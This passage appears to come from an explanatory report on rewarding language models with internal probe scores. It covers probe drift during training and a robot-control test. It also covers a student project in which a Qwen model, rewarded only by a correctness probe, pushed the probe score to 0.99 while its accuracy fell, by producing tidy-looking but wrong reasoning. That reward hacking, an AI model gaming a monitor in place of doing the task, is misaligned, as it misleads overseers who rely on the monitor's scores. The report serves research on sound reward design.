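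Readings can also drift when no probe takes part in the training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics shifted the readings of internal features, though the shifts were small, gradual and mostly in late layers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reported a larger change, in which probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Once realigned, the probes could again read what the model stored. Training a model as an assistant had likewise moved sycophantic answers away from the truth direction. Taking the reward's readings from a frozen copy of the model avoids this drift, but a monitor on the finished model still needs to be rechecked.

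### Rewards that rose while results did not

A reading that predicts success can still be useless as a goal. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested this in a simulator with Octo, a model that controls a robot. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find features associated with success. Without any training, a program then picked the action that scored highest on those features from several candidates. The chosen actions scored well above random choices, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four episodes are very few, and part of the loss came from how the program generated candidates, since a version without the feature scores succeeded only three times.

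A clearer failure comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). The project trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on a puzzle in which it must write an equation that uses each given number once and reaches a target. For example, given 97, 11 and 46, it can reach 62 with 97 − 46 + 11. A linear probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted, with an AUROC of 0.98, whether its answer would be right. Using the probe only to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

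The next experiment used the probe's score as the entire reward. For about 30 updates, the score and the accuracy stayed close together. After 100 updates, the score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99 and accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from a less trained version of the model, accuracy began to fall almost immediately and went from 30% to 17%.

The probe had learned to detect tidy reasoning instead of correctness. In its training data, correct answers tended to follow tidy reasoning with phrases like "let me" and "step by step". Yeung and Ramaswamy tracked seven such markers and found at least three of them in 15% of the responses from the model that had supplied the probe's data, and in every response after the second run. By then the markers had almost no correlation with correctness. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model laid out its reasoning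 neatly but gave the wrong answer, (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

The AUROC of 0.98 was higher than that of any probe in Goodfire's system, but it did not indicate this because such answers had been rare before training.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also read the activations from a separate copy, but they reloaded that copy from the latest version of the model in every round, so changes in the model's activations could affect later rewards. Goodfire's frozen copy prevents this feedback. This feedback is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the exploit was visible in the text and a frozen copy might have rewarded it too. Goodfire also used a much larger model, extra checks on the text, one-tenth the learning rate and a drift penalty with 20 times the weight. No experiment has isolated which of these differences mattered.

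Multiplying the probe's score by a real check of the answer prevented the collapse. The check gives 1 for a correct equation and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.1 however high its probe score. Final accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary training, but the difference was too small to be reliable. This remedy needs an exact check of every answer, and Goodfire turned to probes because long factual answers have no easy exact check.
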